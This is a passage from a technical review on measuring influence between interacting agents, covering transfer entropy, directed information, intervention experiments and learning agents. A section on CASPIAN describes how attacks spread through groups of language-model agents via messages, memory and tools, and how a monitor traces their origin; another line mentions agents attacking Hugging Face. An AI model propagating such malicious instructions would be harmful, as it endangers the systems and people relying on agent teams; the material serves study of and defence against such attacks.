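Transfer entropy does not measure how strongly an agent would respond to an intervention. The values in the last row of the table differ even though the influence is 0.3 in each case, because agents that carry over their outcomes vary more and so account for more of each other's variation. Transfer entropy is also low for an agent that rarely uses its influence, such as the safety reviewer in "Deciding what to measure and what to record".

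### Directed information and other agents

In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, A's past helps predict C even though A has no direct influence on C. Suppose each influence has strength 0.4 and a delay of one round, and half of each agent's last outcome carries over to the next round. A regression of C's outcome on the last outcomes of A and C gives an estimated influence of about 0.10 for A. Adding B's last outcome to the regression reduces this estimate to zero.

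Quinn, Kiyavash and Coleman (2012), in *Directed Information Graphs*, build whole networks in this way. They use directed information, a quantity that the engineer Hans Marko introduced:

I(j → i) = Σ_t I(y_j^(t−1) ; y_i(t) | y_i^(t−1))

The superscript t − 1 means all outcomes before round t. Ordinary mutual information between the two series has the same form, except that it uses j's entire record, including its future, instead of only its past. Removing the future breaks the symmetry between i and j. If the agents' behavior follows the same rules throughout and depends only on recent rounds, each term soon equals the transfer entropy, so the total over n rounds is about n times the transfer entropy.

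To separate direct from indirect influence, the investigator also holds the past of a set K of other agents fixed:

I(j → i ‖ K) = Σ_t I(y_j^(t−1) ; y_i(t) | y_i^(t−1), y_K^(t−1))

A directed information graph has an arrow from j to i if this quantity is above zero when K contains all the remaining agents. Quinn and colleagues show that the graph is unique under two assumptions. One is strict causality, which means that the agents' outcomes in the current round are independent of one another given everyone's past. Granger argued that this assumption is reasonable if the recording is frequent enough and includes all the relevant processes. If the assumption fails, the method still finds the delayed influences but misses those within a round.

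The other assumption is that every combination of outcomes has some chance of occurring, which rules out exact copying. Suppose B always repeats A's last message, and C responds only to B. B's past doesn't improve a prediction of C that already uses A's past, because A's messages determine what B wrote. A's past doesn't improve a prediction that already uses B's, because C responds only to B. The graph therefore has no arrow into C, even though B influences it. Language-model agents that forward text unchanged can create this problem.

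### When the record skips rounds

Recording outcomes too rarely can make an indirect influence look direct. Suppose the log contains only every second round of the same chain, with influences of 0.4 and a carry-over of 0.5. A's outcome reaches C in two steps, through a value of B that the log omits. The regression therefore produces an estimate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A's direct influence on C, even though B is among the recorded agents.

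| Rounds recorded | Own carry-over | A on B, and B on C | A on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Every second round | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Every fourth round | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

When the log includes only every fourth round, the false influence is larger than either of the real ones. When it includes every second round, the regression's errors for A and B correlate at 0.15, which wouldn't happen if the log were complete. This correlation is only a partial warning of missing rounds, because a shock that hits both agents would also produce one.

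Skipping rounds can also hide influence completely. For the two agents that affect each other with strength 0.3 and carry over none of their own outcomes, each agent's outcome affects its own outcome two rounds later with strength 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and has no effect on the other agent's outcome in that round. If the log contains only every second round, two unrelated agents that each carry over 0.3 of their own outcomes produce exactly the same data, so logging more rounds this way cannot distinguish mutual influence from none.

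Conversations have a related problem, because agents usually take turns within a round. Suppose A speaks first, carrying over half of its last outcome, and B reads A's message before replying in the same round. If A's influence on B is 0.4, a regression on the previous round's outcomes estimates it at 0.2, because A's earlier message only partly predicts the one B has just read. If A carries over nothing, the estimate is zero. The remedy is to use the order of messages instead of the round number, and to predict each message from everything its sender had read by then.

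### Hidden causes and hidden agents

A shared cause that reaches two agents at different times can look exactly like influence. Suppose two pricing bots use the same feed of wholesale prices, which changes unpredictably from round to round. Bot A reacts after one round and bot C after two, and a change of one standard deviation in the feed moves each bot's price by 0.6 standard deviations. A's last price then predicts C's next price with a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The transfer entropy is 0.10 bits from A to C and zero in the other direction, although neither bot affects the other.

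Including the feed in the regression solves the problem only if the delay is right. A's apparent influence falls to zero when the regression includes the feed's value from two rounds ago, but the estimate stays at 0.36 when it includes only the value from the previous round. Including several past values of any recorded shared cause is therefore safer than guessing how quickly each agent reacts.

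Even a cause that reaches both agents at once is a problem if it changes slowly. Suppose task easiness affects each agent with strength 0.6 and correlates at 0.8 from one round to the next. Each agent's last outcome then helps predict how easy the next task will be, so the regression gives a false influence of 0.21 in each direction. Traits that never change are the extreme case, and "When a shared cause makes agents move together" explains why lagged regressions can't remove their effect if nobody recorded them.

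Quinn and colleagues inferred which of 16 news organizations influenced which of 48 other Twitter accounts in posting about events in the Middle East. They used only the times of the tweets, without their content or the list of who followed whom, and report that their algorithms found many influences accurately. But a news organization can post within minutes of an event and a user an hour later, even if the user learned about it on television. The order of their tweets can then suggest an influence that didn't exist. Controlling for the other organizations' tweets removes only some of this effect, because the event itself isn't in the data.

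Unrecorded agents cause similar errors. *Reconstructing network structures from partial measurements* (Tyloo, Delabays and Jacquod, 2021) simulated 100 interacting agents and recorded only ten. An established method infers the network by inverting the matrix of correlations between the agents' states. When applied to the ten recorded agents, it linked every pair and estimated some links to be about three times too strong. Inverting the matrix controls for the other recorded agents, but it can't control for the 90 unrecorded ones.

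An alternative method correlates the agents' rates of change instead of their states. When brief, independent disturbances hit agents near a stable equilibrium, the correlation between two agents' rates of change directly measures the link between them, without inverting a matrix. In a simulation of ten agents, this recovered the links and their strengths. However, the method assumes that the two agents in each pair influence each other equally, so it can't identify the direction of influence. It also requires outcomes that change continuously, which scores and messages rarely do.

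### Groups that coordinate without talking

Sometimes the past actions of two agents help to predict a third agent's next action only when they are considered together. Suppose an editing agent asks for a second check exactly when two reviewers disagreed in the previous round, and the reviewers' verdicts are as random as independent coin tosses. Neither verdict alone helps to predict the request, so the transfer entropy from each reviewer to the editor is zero. Together, the two verdicts predict the request perfectly, providing 1 bit of information. If we condition on one reviewer's past, the transfer entropy from the other is the full 1 bit. A directed information graph would therefore contain two arrows of 1 bit each, although there is only 1 bit to explain.

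*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) recommends dividing such information into three parts. Unique information comes from only one source, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information requires both. An agent's measured contribution is its unique plus redundant information when the other source is ignored, and its unique plus synergistic information when the other source is held fixed. The two reviewers are a case of pure synergy. If they always agreed and the editor followed them, their information would be entirely redundant, and each would get 1 bit when the other was ignored and zero when the other was held fixed.

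*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy over time in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of the group, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so the members usually need to behave differently from one another for the group to succeed.

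There were 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, job and personality. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much information about their next guesses was available only from their two current guesses together. He compared the result with shuffled versions of the same data. Swapping guesses among agents within a round removes any lasting roles, and shuffling blocks of time breaks the connection between successive rounds. He also removed time trends and compared the groups with simulated agents that mechanically halve the remaining range after each round's feedback.

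On this measure, 32% of groups showed significant synergy. A different test compared how well the group's total error predicted its own next value with the sum of the individual agents' predictions. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, though the pooled results were highly significant. The evidence is therefore about groups in general, and using either test to diagnose a particular group would be risky.

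The conditions differed most clearly in how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error. The guesses carried significant information about that error only when agents had been told to think about the others. A stricter check, with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two and the mechanical agents as a baseline, also found significant synergy only in that condition (p = 0.025). The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions.

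Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment is good evidence that prompts change how a group coordinates, but it doesn't show which agent influenced which. The synergy of a pair is symmetric, and the value reported for each group is the median over all its pairs. The agents also had no direct contact, so any influence had to pass through the feedback, which reached all ten at once. Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order in time. Riedl and Rosas add that synergy in observed data is not the same as synergy under intervention, and they recommend randomizing a prompt or removing a component before drawing causal conclusions.

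### Tracing an attack through a group

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, use a form of transfer entropy to detect attacks that spread from one language-model agent to others. Their system monitors four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use and execution data such as delays and errors. For each channel c, the influence of agent j on agent i in turn t is

a_ij^c(t) = I(u_j^c(t) ; v_i^c(t) | h_i^c(t − 1))

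Here u is a short list of numbers describing what j sent, v describes i's behavior, and h is a running average of i's earlier behavior in that channel. CASPIAN first predicts i's behavior from h and then measures how strongly the prediction error depends on what j sent. It considers only pairs that the system's design allows to interact.

Unlike standard transfer entropy, the formula compares the two agents within the same turn. The direction of influence comes mainly from the log, which lists a sender and a receiver for each event. The formula controls for the receiver's own history but not for the behavior of other agents. If A sends the same instruction to B and C, and B then writes to C, part of A's influence on C can appear to come from B.

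CASPIAN raises an alarm about an attack when the total influence in the group grows, the two strongest patterns of spread become more similar in strength, and further checks confirm the attack. It then names three agents: the origin, which has the most outgoing influence when the alarm conditions first appear; the amplifier, which sends out the most influence relative to what it receives; and the bridge, which both receives and passes on a lot of influence.

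The researchers ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks for groups of agents. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, CASPIAN detected 87% of attacks in the AutoGen framework, including 79% within five turns of the start. The best competing detector that also uses the pattern of interactions detected 65%, and a language model that read the complete record detected 71%. The paper's detection rates are inconsistent for a framework in which agents debate one another. The rate is 84% in the comparison with other detectors, but 72% to 76% for every type of attack in the breakdown.

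Conditioning on the receiver's history appears to improve detection. When the researchers replaced their measure with mutual information that ignores this history, the detection rate over all frameworks fell from 79% to 60%. Using messages alone reduced the rate to 61%, so much of the evidence was in the other three channels.

Among successful attacks, CASPIAN correctly identified the origin in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of scenarios. It correctly identified the amplifier in 69% to 81%, the bridge in 65% to 73%, and all three in only 33% to 51%. The true origin is known with unusual certainty because the scenario determines which agent receives the malicious instruction. These results therefore support using CASPIAN to find where an attack started, but they are weaker evidence that its scores measure ordinary influence between agents, which is probably subtler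 than an attack and has no known starting point.

Venkatesh and colleagues use "causal influence" to mean "directed, history-conditioned predictive dependence", and they state that CASPIAN has no access to interventions while it runs. They expect conditioning on history to reduce false influence from shared prompts and tasks, but it can do so only to the extent that an agent's history already reflects them. A document that reaches two agents for the first time in the same turn can still make one seem to influence the other.

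### How many rounds are enough

The number of rounds an investigator needs depends mostly on the strength of the influence. For two agents without carry-over, a lagged regression needs about 80 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting an influence of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. An influence of 0.1 takes about 780 rounds. With only 20 rounds, the chance of detecting an influence of 0.3 is less than a third. Each additional agent or delay also adds coefficients to estimate. With ten agents and three past rounds each, the equation for a single agent has 31 coefficients, including the constant, and needs at least 31 rounds of data.

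Transfer entropy needs more data if it doesn't assume normal distributions. The simplest estimate sorts outcomes into m categories and counts how often each combination occurs. If two agents are unrelated, this estimate is still above zero, on average by about

m(m − 1)² / (2T) nats

for T rounds and one round of history. With two categories and 20 rounds, that is 0.05 nats or 0.07 bits, about the same as the transfer entropy of the real influence of 0.3 in the first example. Reducing the error to this level with ten categories takes about 8,000 rounds. With two categories but eight other agents held fixed, it takes about 5,000, because the agents' pasts can combine in 512 ways. Comparing the estimate with shuffled data, as Riedl does, corrects the average error but not the loss of precision.

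A discussion between language models may last only ten turns, so it usually makes sense to combine many runs. But some runs have easier tasks than others, so a regression on the combined data can find influence between agents that never interact, as the path model did in "When a shared cause makes agents move together". If easiness doesn't change within a run, giving each run its own constant in the regression removes this error but creates another. With ten turns per run, an agent that carries over 0.5 of its last outcome appears to carry over only about 0.3. If every task has several runs, it is better to subtract the average outcome of the same task's other runs at the same turn.

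Runs of different lengths are another difficulty. In Riedl's experiment, a group stopped as soon as it succeeded, so struggling groups produced more data and had more time to develop synergy. About 23% of groups finished before the tenth round. When Riedl used only the first ten rounds, the test based on the group's error remained significant only for agents told to think about the others.

When outcomes are text rather than numbers, an investigator must first choose how to convert them into categories or lists of numbers, because two messages are almost never identical. If the conversion mostly captures the topic, it can miss the moment when one agent adopts another's plan, because both were already writing about the same subject. To work with short records, CASPIAN compresses each event into a short list of numbers, smooths over turns and pulls uncertain estimates towards a simpler pattern,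 so its early scores depend partly on the settings for these steps. Asking every agent for a probability after each turn avoids the conversion and gives a regression one number per agent, but it captures only influence on the question the agents were asked.

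## Testing influence by intervention

The operator of a group of agents can change one agent and see how the others respond. If the operator randomly chooses which runs get the change, the runs with and without it have equally hard tasks on average, so any systematic difference in the other agents' outcomes is an effect of the change. These experiments would fill in the last two columns of the four-structures table in the first section. However, each way of changing an agent estimates a different influence, and most change more than the operator intends.

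### Ways to intervene

| Intervention | What it estimates | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Silence agent A | Effect of having A in the group at all | Other agents get shorter prompts and take over A's work |
| Replace A's message with one A wrote in another run | Effect of what A said in this particular run | The new message may not fit the conversation |
| Set A's output at random | A's total influence on every other agent | Some outputs may be ones A would never produce |
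| Randomise A's private input | Influence of A's outcome, as a ratio of two responses | Other agents directly, if the input leaks |
| Cut the link from A to B | Effect of B reading A's messages directly | B gets a shorter prompt |
| Switch off all interaction | Combined effect of interaction on each agent | Agents do less work and remember less |

The result of silencing an agent can be hard to interpret. If five agents share 100 subtasks, removing one raises each remaining agent's load from 20 to 25. Their scores may fall because they have more to do, even if they never used anything the missing agent wrote. One remedy is to let the agent do its share of the work but withhold its messages. Another is to replace its messages with neutral text of the same length, as Liu did with Wikipedia passages in the experiment on stereotypes.

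Replacing a message keeps the prompt about the same length. Suppose a coder's score falls by 0.4 standard deviations when the reviewer is removed, but by only 0.1 when the coder instead receives comments the reviewer wrote about a different program. Then 0.3 of the 0.4 drop comes from the coder no longer receiving any comments, perhaps because comments prompt it to check its work, and the other 0.1 depends on what the reviewer said about this program.

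Cutting one link leaves A's influence on B through other agents intact. In a simulator, the operator can also rerun a single step with a different action. Some training methods reward agents for the influence that such reruns reveal (see "Influence among agents that are still learning").

### Recovering direct influence from single-agent experiments

Randomising one agent's output reveals its total influence on the others. Enough such experiments also reveal the direct influences, even if agents influence each other.

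Suppose three forecasting agents, A, B and C, revise their estimates of some quantity until the estimates settle. In the influence matrix, A's influence on B is B_BA = 0.5, B's influence on A is B_AB = 0.2, and B's influence on C is B_CB = 0.4. All other direct influences are zero. The experimenter doesn't know any of these values. In each experiment, the experimenter holds one agent's estimate at a random value and records the others' final estimates.

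| Agent whose estimate rises by 1 | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Fixing A's estimate also breaks the loop between A and B, because B can no longer change A. B therefore moves by exactly 0.5. In "When agents influence each other", the two influences were the same but the feedback continued, so a private input raised the researcher's score by 1.11 and the writer's by 0.56.

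C moves by 0.2 when A does, which might look like a direct influence. To find out, let x be A's direct influence on C and z be B's. Raising A by 1 reaches C directly and through B, which rises by 0.5. Raising B by 1 reaches C directly and through A, which rises by 0.2. This gives two equations:

x + 0.5z = 0.2

0.2x + z = 0.4

Subtracting half of the second equation from the first leaves 0.9x = 0, so A has no direct influence on C, and z = 0.4. If C had moved by 0.3 in the first experiment, A's direct influence would have been 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

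For any number of agents, let T be the matrix whose entry T_ij is the response of agent i to agent j, with ones on the diagonal. The direct influence of agent j on agent i is then

B_ij = −(T⁻¹)_ij / (T⁻¹)_ii

*Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) proves that experiments on each agent separately are enough to determine every direct influence in a linear system, even one with loops and hidden shared causes. Randomising an agent stops its usual causes from affecting it, so a hidden cause can no longer make it correlate with the others. The proof doesn't need the PC algorithm's faithfulness assumption, so it holds even when influences cancel out.

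Their general condition is that, for every ordered pair of agents i and u, at least one experiment must randomise i while leaving u free to respond. Randomising several agents at once, independently of one another, can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed. With 50 agents, eight experiments are enough if each agent is randomised in a different set of four. There are 70 such sets, and any two of them each contain an experiment that the other lacks. The drawback is that about half of the group behaves at random in every experiment.

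The method assumes that the agents settle in every experiment and that the relations are linear. The estimated influences also depend on which agents are recorded. In an example from Hyttinen and colleagues, agent 1 influences agent 2 directly with strength −0.7 and through a third agent with strength −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64, while agent 2 influences agent 1 with strength 0.9. If nobody records the third agent, agent 1's direct influence appears to be −1.34. The product of the two influences is then about −1.2, which suggests feedback that grows without limit, although the full group does settle.

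Errors in the responses also carry over to the estimates of direct influence. With 400 runs per experiment and noise of about one unit, each response has a standard error of about 0.05. In the example, the estimate of A's direct influence on C then has a standard error of 0.07, so an estimate of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.13 to 0.13.

### An experiment that switches interaction off

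In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested what happens when identical agents talk to each other. Each run of their test, SocCogEval, used eight copies of the model Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. The agents had to divide a budget, which was $10 million for community grants in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a company adopt AI in the Riverton scenario.

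The main outcome had nothing to do with budgets. Before and after the discussion, each agent answered a ten-question personality questionnaire that scores five traits. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores, and the average over the eight agents gives one number per run. Zheng and colleagues compared these conditions:

| Condition | Private briefs | What agents did for 30 rounds | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
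|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Two versions | Talked in pairs within two separate groups | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| C3 | None | Talked in pairs within two separate groups | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| C4 | Two versions | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| C5 | None | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| C6 | Two versions | Wrote alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

In another condition, C1, all eight agents had the same brief and could talk to any other agent. C1 had seven runs per scenario and served only as a reference, because it differed from C2 in both the briefs and the network.

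The main comparison is between C2 and C4, which have the same briefs and differ only in whether the agents interact. Interaction raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and by 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. The p-values come from an exact permutation test. There are 1,287 ways to split thirteen runs into groups of eight and five, and in Greenfield no other split gives a difference as large as the observed one, so p = 1/1,287.

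Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the result. Even agents with no briefs and no interaction drifted by about 1, because the model sampled its answers with randomness. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire without that randomness, agents in C4 gave identical answers before and after, and the difference between C2 and C4 grew to 1.23 in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton.

The solo condition, C6, changes the interpretation considerably because writing without a partner reproduced about three quarters of the shift. Each agent wrote three private texts about the budget per round and stored a memory of them, which matched the number of model calls in C2. Drift was higher than in C4 by 0.688 in Greenfield (p = 0.016) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = 0.008).

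The remaining differences between talking and writing alone were 0.230 (p = 0.14) and 0.200 (p = 0.39). The experiment is good evidence that 30 rounds of activity change how these agents answer unrelated questions, but only weak evidence that their partners caused the change. Judging by the variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting differences of this size would require about 20 runs per condition in Greenfield and 50 in Riverton.

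The agents' descriptions of their own budget positions are better evidence that they influenced each other. In Greenfield, wording overlapped more within groups than between groups, and this gap grew from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30. Among agents writing alone, the gap stayed near 0.025. Part of the growth may just be vocabulary that agents picked up in conversation. The researchers also chose this measure after the experiment.

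Results for other models vary widely. With eight runs against five, interaction raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's drift by 1.65 in Greenfield and 1.29 in Riverton, but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 0.11 and 0.00. These models had no solo condition, so it isn't clear how much of their drift came from other agents.

### Counting runs instead of agents

Agents in the same run share a history, so their outcomes aren't independent pieces of evidence about an intervention. If eight agents' outcomes correlate at 0.36, the formula from "When a shared cause makes agents move together" gives an effective sample size of

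8 / (1 + 7 × 0.36) ≈ 2.3

Adding agents to the run helps very little, because the run's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. Getting more evidence than that requires more runs.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one replicate. This rule is right, but their measurements hardly support the claim that interaction creates the dependence. Within runs, the agents' drifts correlated at −0.08 and 0.03 in the two interacting conditions, and at 0.13 and 0.04 among agents that had the same briefs but never talked. Each estimate is imprecise because it comes from five to eight runs, and other outcomes may correlate much more strongly. It is better to justify counting runs rather than agents on the grounds that agents in the same run could have influenced each other, and nobody knows in advance by how much.

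Treating agents as independent can make weak evidence look very strong. In an additional test, the researchers turned off the module that extracts structured memories and compared three interacting runs with three runs without briefs or interaction. In Greenfield, all three interacting runs had more drift than any of the others. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to the two conditions, three to each, and two of them separate the conditions completely, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. This is the lowest value the test can give with three runs against three. A test that treated the 48 agents as independent gave p = 0.00000006 from the same data.

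With four runs against four, the lowest possible value is 2/70 ≈ 0.03. But reaching significance is possible only if the effect is large compared with the variation between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each arm of the experiment needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

runs, or slightly more for small samples.

| Effect, in standard deviations of the run's outcome | Runs per arm |
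|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |

The difference between C2 and C4 in Greenfield was about 3.5 of these standard deviations, so 13 runs were enough to detect it. Influence between two particular agents will usually be much smaller.

Running the same tasks in both arms reduces the number of runs needed. If the outcomes of two runs of the same task correlate at 0.36, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 250 tasks with two runs each, or 500 runs instead of 780.

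### Cutting links one at a time

An operator can test each link between agents instead of silencing whole agents. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* does this to find links that a group can do without. Its method, E2-Explainer, starts from a communication network that another program designed and proceeds as follows.

1. It blocks the message on one link and runs the group again with the same agents, prompts, settings and other links.
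2. It subtracts the new task score from the original one. A positive difference means that the link helped.
3. It also measures how stable the final answer is. It runs the original network and each altered network five times, groups answers with the same meaning, and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Five matching answers have an entropy of zero, while a split of three to two gives 0.67 nats. If cutting a link raises the entropy, the link gets a higher rating.
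4. It combines the two measures, ranks the links and keeps as many of the best as the operator's budget allows. It also makes sure that the remaining network can still run.

Testing 20 links this way takes 105 runs per question. The researchers therefore train a separate model on the results to predict which links to keep, so that a new network doesn't need the tests. They report that this reduces communication and performs competitively on six reasoning and coding benchmarks. Random cuts work much less well, since most of them reduced accuracy in a preliminary experiment.

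The method's criterion comes from Granger, but blocking a message is an intervention, so the method avoids the problem of shared causes that affects Granger's test. It measures a link's contribution to the team's result, so it misses influence that leaves the task score unchanged, such as a message that changes the reader's answer from one wrong number to another. It also gives harmful links a contribution of zero, the same score as links that do nothing.

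Cutting one link at a time can miss influence when two links are redundant. Suppose a final agent receives the correct answer from both A and B, and either message would be enough. Cutting either link alone doesn't change the outcome, so neither appears to have any influence, but cutting both makes the team fail.

Shapley values solve this by averaging each agent's contribution over all the groups it could join. If either A or B alone is enough for success, each gets half the credit. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a causal model to divide a team's result among its members. With 20 agents there are more than a million possible groups, so the method uses a random sample. Shapley values still show only how much each agent contributed to the result, not which agents influenced which others.

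### Randomising some of the time

An operator can randomise only some of an agent's actions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026), each agent follows its trained policy with probability 1 − σ at every step and otherwise chooses an action at random, so σ is the strength of the intervention. In three coordination games with two to four agents, the errors in the inferred causal network fell steadily as σ increased.

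Random actions help because trained agents are too predictable. If a robot always gives way when another approaches, the records contain no case in which it doesn't. An algorithm then can't determine whether the other robot's next move was a response to the first robot giving way or to the situation in which they met. A few random actions by the first robot add cases in which it doesn't give way.

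Ghosh also found that more accurate causal networks were associated with better predictions across 1,240 trained models. But this association disappeared among models trained at the same σ. Stronger intervention had improved both the networks and the predictions, so σ was a shared cause (see "When a shared cause makes agents move together"). For prediction, then, the random actions mattered more than the accuracy of the network inferred from them.

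The inferred networks mostly describe how actions affect positions and rewards, so the result applies only indirectly to influence between agents. The method also discards links within a single step, because a hidden common intention could have produced them. It would therefore miss one agent's reaction to another within the same step.

When a group has real work to do, choosing how much to intervene means balancing information against disruption. Suppose an operator replaces one of A's messages in a random share of runs to test whether it matters. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 780 runs if the message is replaced in half of them, and about 2,200 if it is replaced in a tenth. The second design takes more runs but replaces the message in only about 220 of them, compared with about 390 in the first, so operators with plenty of routine runs may prefer it.

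### Changing an agent's rules instead of its output

The interventions so far change what an agent receives or produces in a given run. One can also change the rules by which agents act, or by which the environment responds to them, and give the other agents time to adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed.

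Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to move left or right, but 25% of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30% for going left.

If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in a single trial without the mouse knowing, the mouse still goes right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials from now on, the mouse learns to go left. The first experiment changes a value, and the second changes a mechanism, which is the rule that generates the value. Only the second shows that the location of the cheese influences the mouse's policy.

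Kenton and colleagues give each variable a partner that represents its mechanism and then test every ordered pair. They vary the first item, hold everything outside the pair fixed, and see if the second responds. A further test shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. When its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is.

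The same tests can separate direct from indirect influence between learning systems. In a common training method, an actor chooses the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic learns to predict rewards. If the environment starts to respond differently to actions, the critic eventually changes how it rates them and the actor changes how it chooses them. But if the critic's way of rating actions stays fixed, the actor's way of choosing them does too, so the environment influences how the actor chooses only through the critic.

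Suppose a regulator wants to know whether one pricing bot influences another. Overriding the first bot's price for a day shows how the second reacts under its current pricing rule. Changing the first bot's rule for months while the second keeps training shows whether the second learns a different rule. The second bot might ignore a one-day price change but still learn to charge more if the first bot's new rule makes undercutting unprofitable.

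The guarantee that the method correctly identifies all the agents assumes that each one learns of every change and responds optimally. A policy that no longer learns cannot adapt, so the experimenter has to retrain it after each change. The method fails when agents share a reward, as many AI teams do. In the paper's example of a robot that helps a human, the method correctly finds which rules depend on which others but treats the human and the robot as a single agent.

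### When intervention misleads or is impossible

Other agents may compensate for an intervention and hide the influence it was meant to reveal. If someone silences one reviewer, a second may start checking more carefully, so the final quality hardly changes even though the first reviewer normally catches most of the errors. Recording what every agent does, not only the team's result, makes this compensation visible. Measuring the effect in the first round after the change also helps, because the other agents have had less time to adjust.

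Agents may also notice that a message doesn't fit. For example, a message from another run can refer to a file that doesn't exist, and an agent that notices this may ignore the message even though it would have followed a genuine one. Using messages from other runs of the same task reduces the problem. Another option is to have the sending agent write several messages at the same point in the conversation and send one at random. These all fit the context, but the experiment then measures only the effect of differences between messages the sender might have written.

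Computing time limits how small an influence an experiment can detect. The 56 main runs of SocCogEval took about 90 hours on high-end graphics processors. At the same average time per run, the 780 runs needed to detect an effect of 0.2 would take about 1,250 hours for one intervention on one agent. With many agents, it makes sense to use exposure logs and lagged regressions first to find the most likely influences, then run experiments only on those where a mistake would have serious consequences.

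Sometimes nobody can run the experiment. Rerunning the attack on Hugging Face with a different founding agent, for example, would require a sealed copy of the environment and a willingness to let agents attack it again. For past events, accidents may substitute for experiments. If an outage took one agent offline for an hour, the others' behaviour during that hour is evidence of that agent's influence, provided that the outage didn't also affect them and wasn't caused by an unusually heavy workload.

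A company can randomise its own pricing bot but not its competitor's, so it can estimate its influence on the competitor but not the reverse. To estimate the competitor's influence, it needs a private input to the competitor's bot, such as a delivery cost that only the competitor pays.

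## Influence among agents that are still learning

The methods in the previous sections assume that agents respond to one another in the same way throughout the records, but agents in training don't. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward, so its response to another agent can change during training. Researchers in this field usually call a run an episode. A training run is the whole sequence of episodes used to train an agent.

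### An influence matrix that moves

Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning Processes*, describe two robots, A and B, that operate a two-man saw. Each robot chooses to push or pull. The saw moves only if one pushes and the other pulls, and both robots then earn a reward of 1. If A pushes with probability p, it earns p on average when B pulls and 1 − p when B pushes. B's influence on A's reward is therefore 2p − 1:

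| Stage of A's training | Probability that A pushes | Gain for A if B pulls instead of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 0 |
| Partly trained | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Trained | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If A had learned to pull instead, B's influence would have ended at −0.8. Neither B nor the saw changes between the rows. An analysis that pools equal numbers of episodes from the three stages estimates an influence of 0.4, which is correct for only one stage.

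Analysing short stretches of training separately reduces this error but makes each estimate less precise. If outcomes are measured in standard deviations, the standard error of an estimated influence is about 0.1 with 100 episodes and about 0.03 with 1,000, but the policies may change a great deal over 1,000 episodes. It is better to save copies of all the policies at regular intervals, switch learning off and run each set of copies together for as many episodes as necessary. The influence then stays constant during measurement, although the result holds only for that stage of training.

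Training can also connect agents that never meet in an episode. If two agents share parameters, training on one agent's experience also changes the other's behaviour. A single critic may also rate every agent's actions during training, even though the agents later act alone. If the critic overrates risky moves for a while, all the agents take more risks and their returns may fall together. The critic is a shared cause here, but it can also transmit influence, because each agent's experience changes the critic that trains the others. The log should therefore include which agents share parameters, a critic or stored experience.

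### Learners that improve together

Two learners that have no contact can have highly correlated returns because both improve with practice. Suppose each learner's return is a rising trend plus independent noise, and the two trends have the same shape. Over the whole of training, the trend has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1. The correlation between the returns is

ρ = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

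A steady rise of about 7 points from the first episode to the last is enough to produce a trend variance of 4.

Lagged regression fails in the same way. Predicting B's return from the previous returns of A and B gives each a coefficient of 4/9 (about 0.44), because both are noisy measures of how far training has progressed. Predicting A's return the same way gives the same coefficients, so the two learners appear to influence each other.

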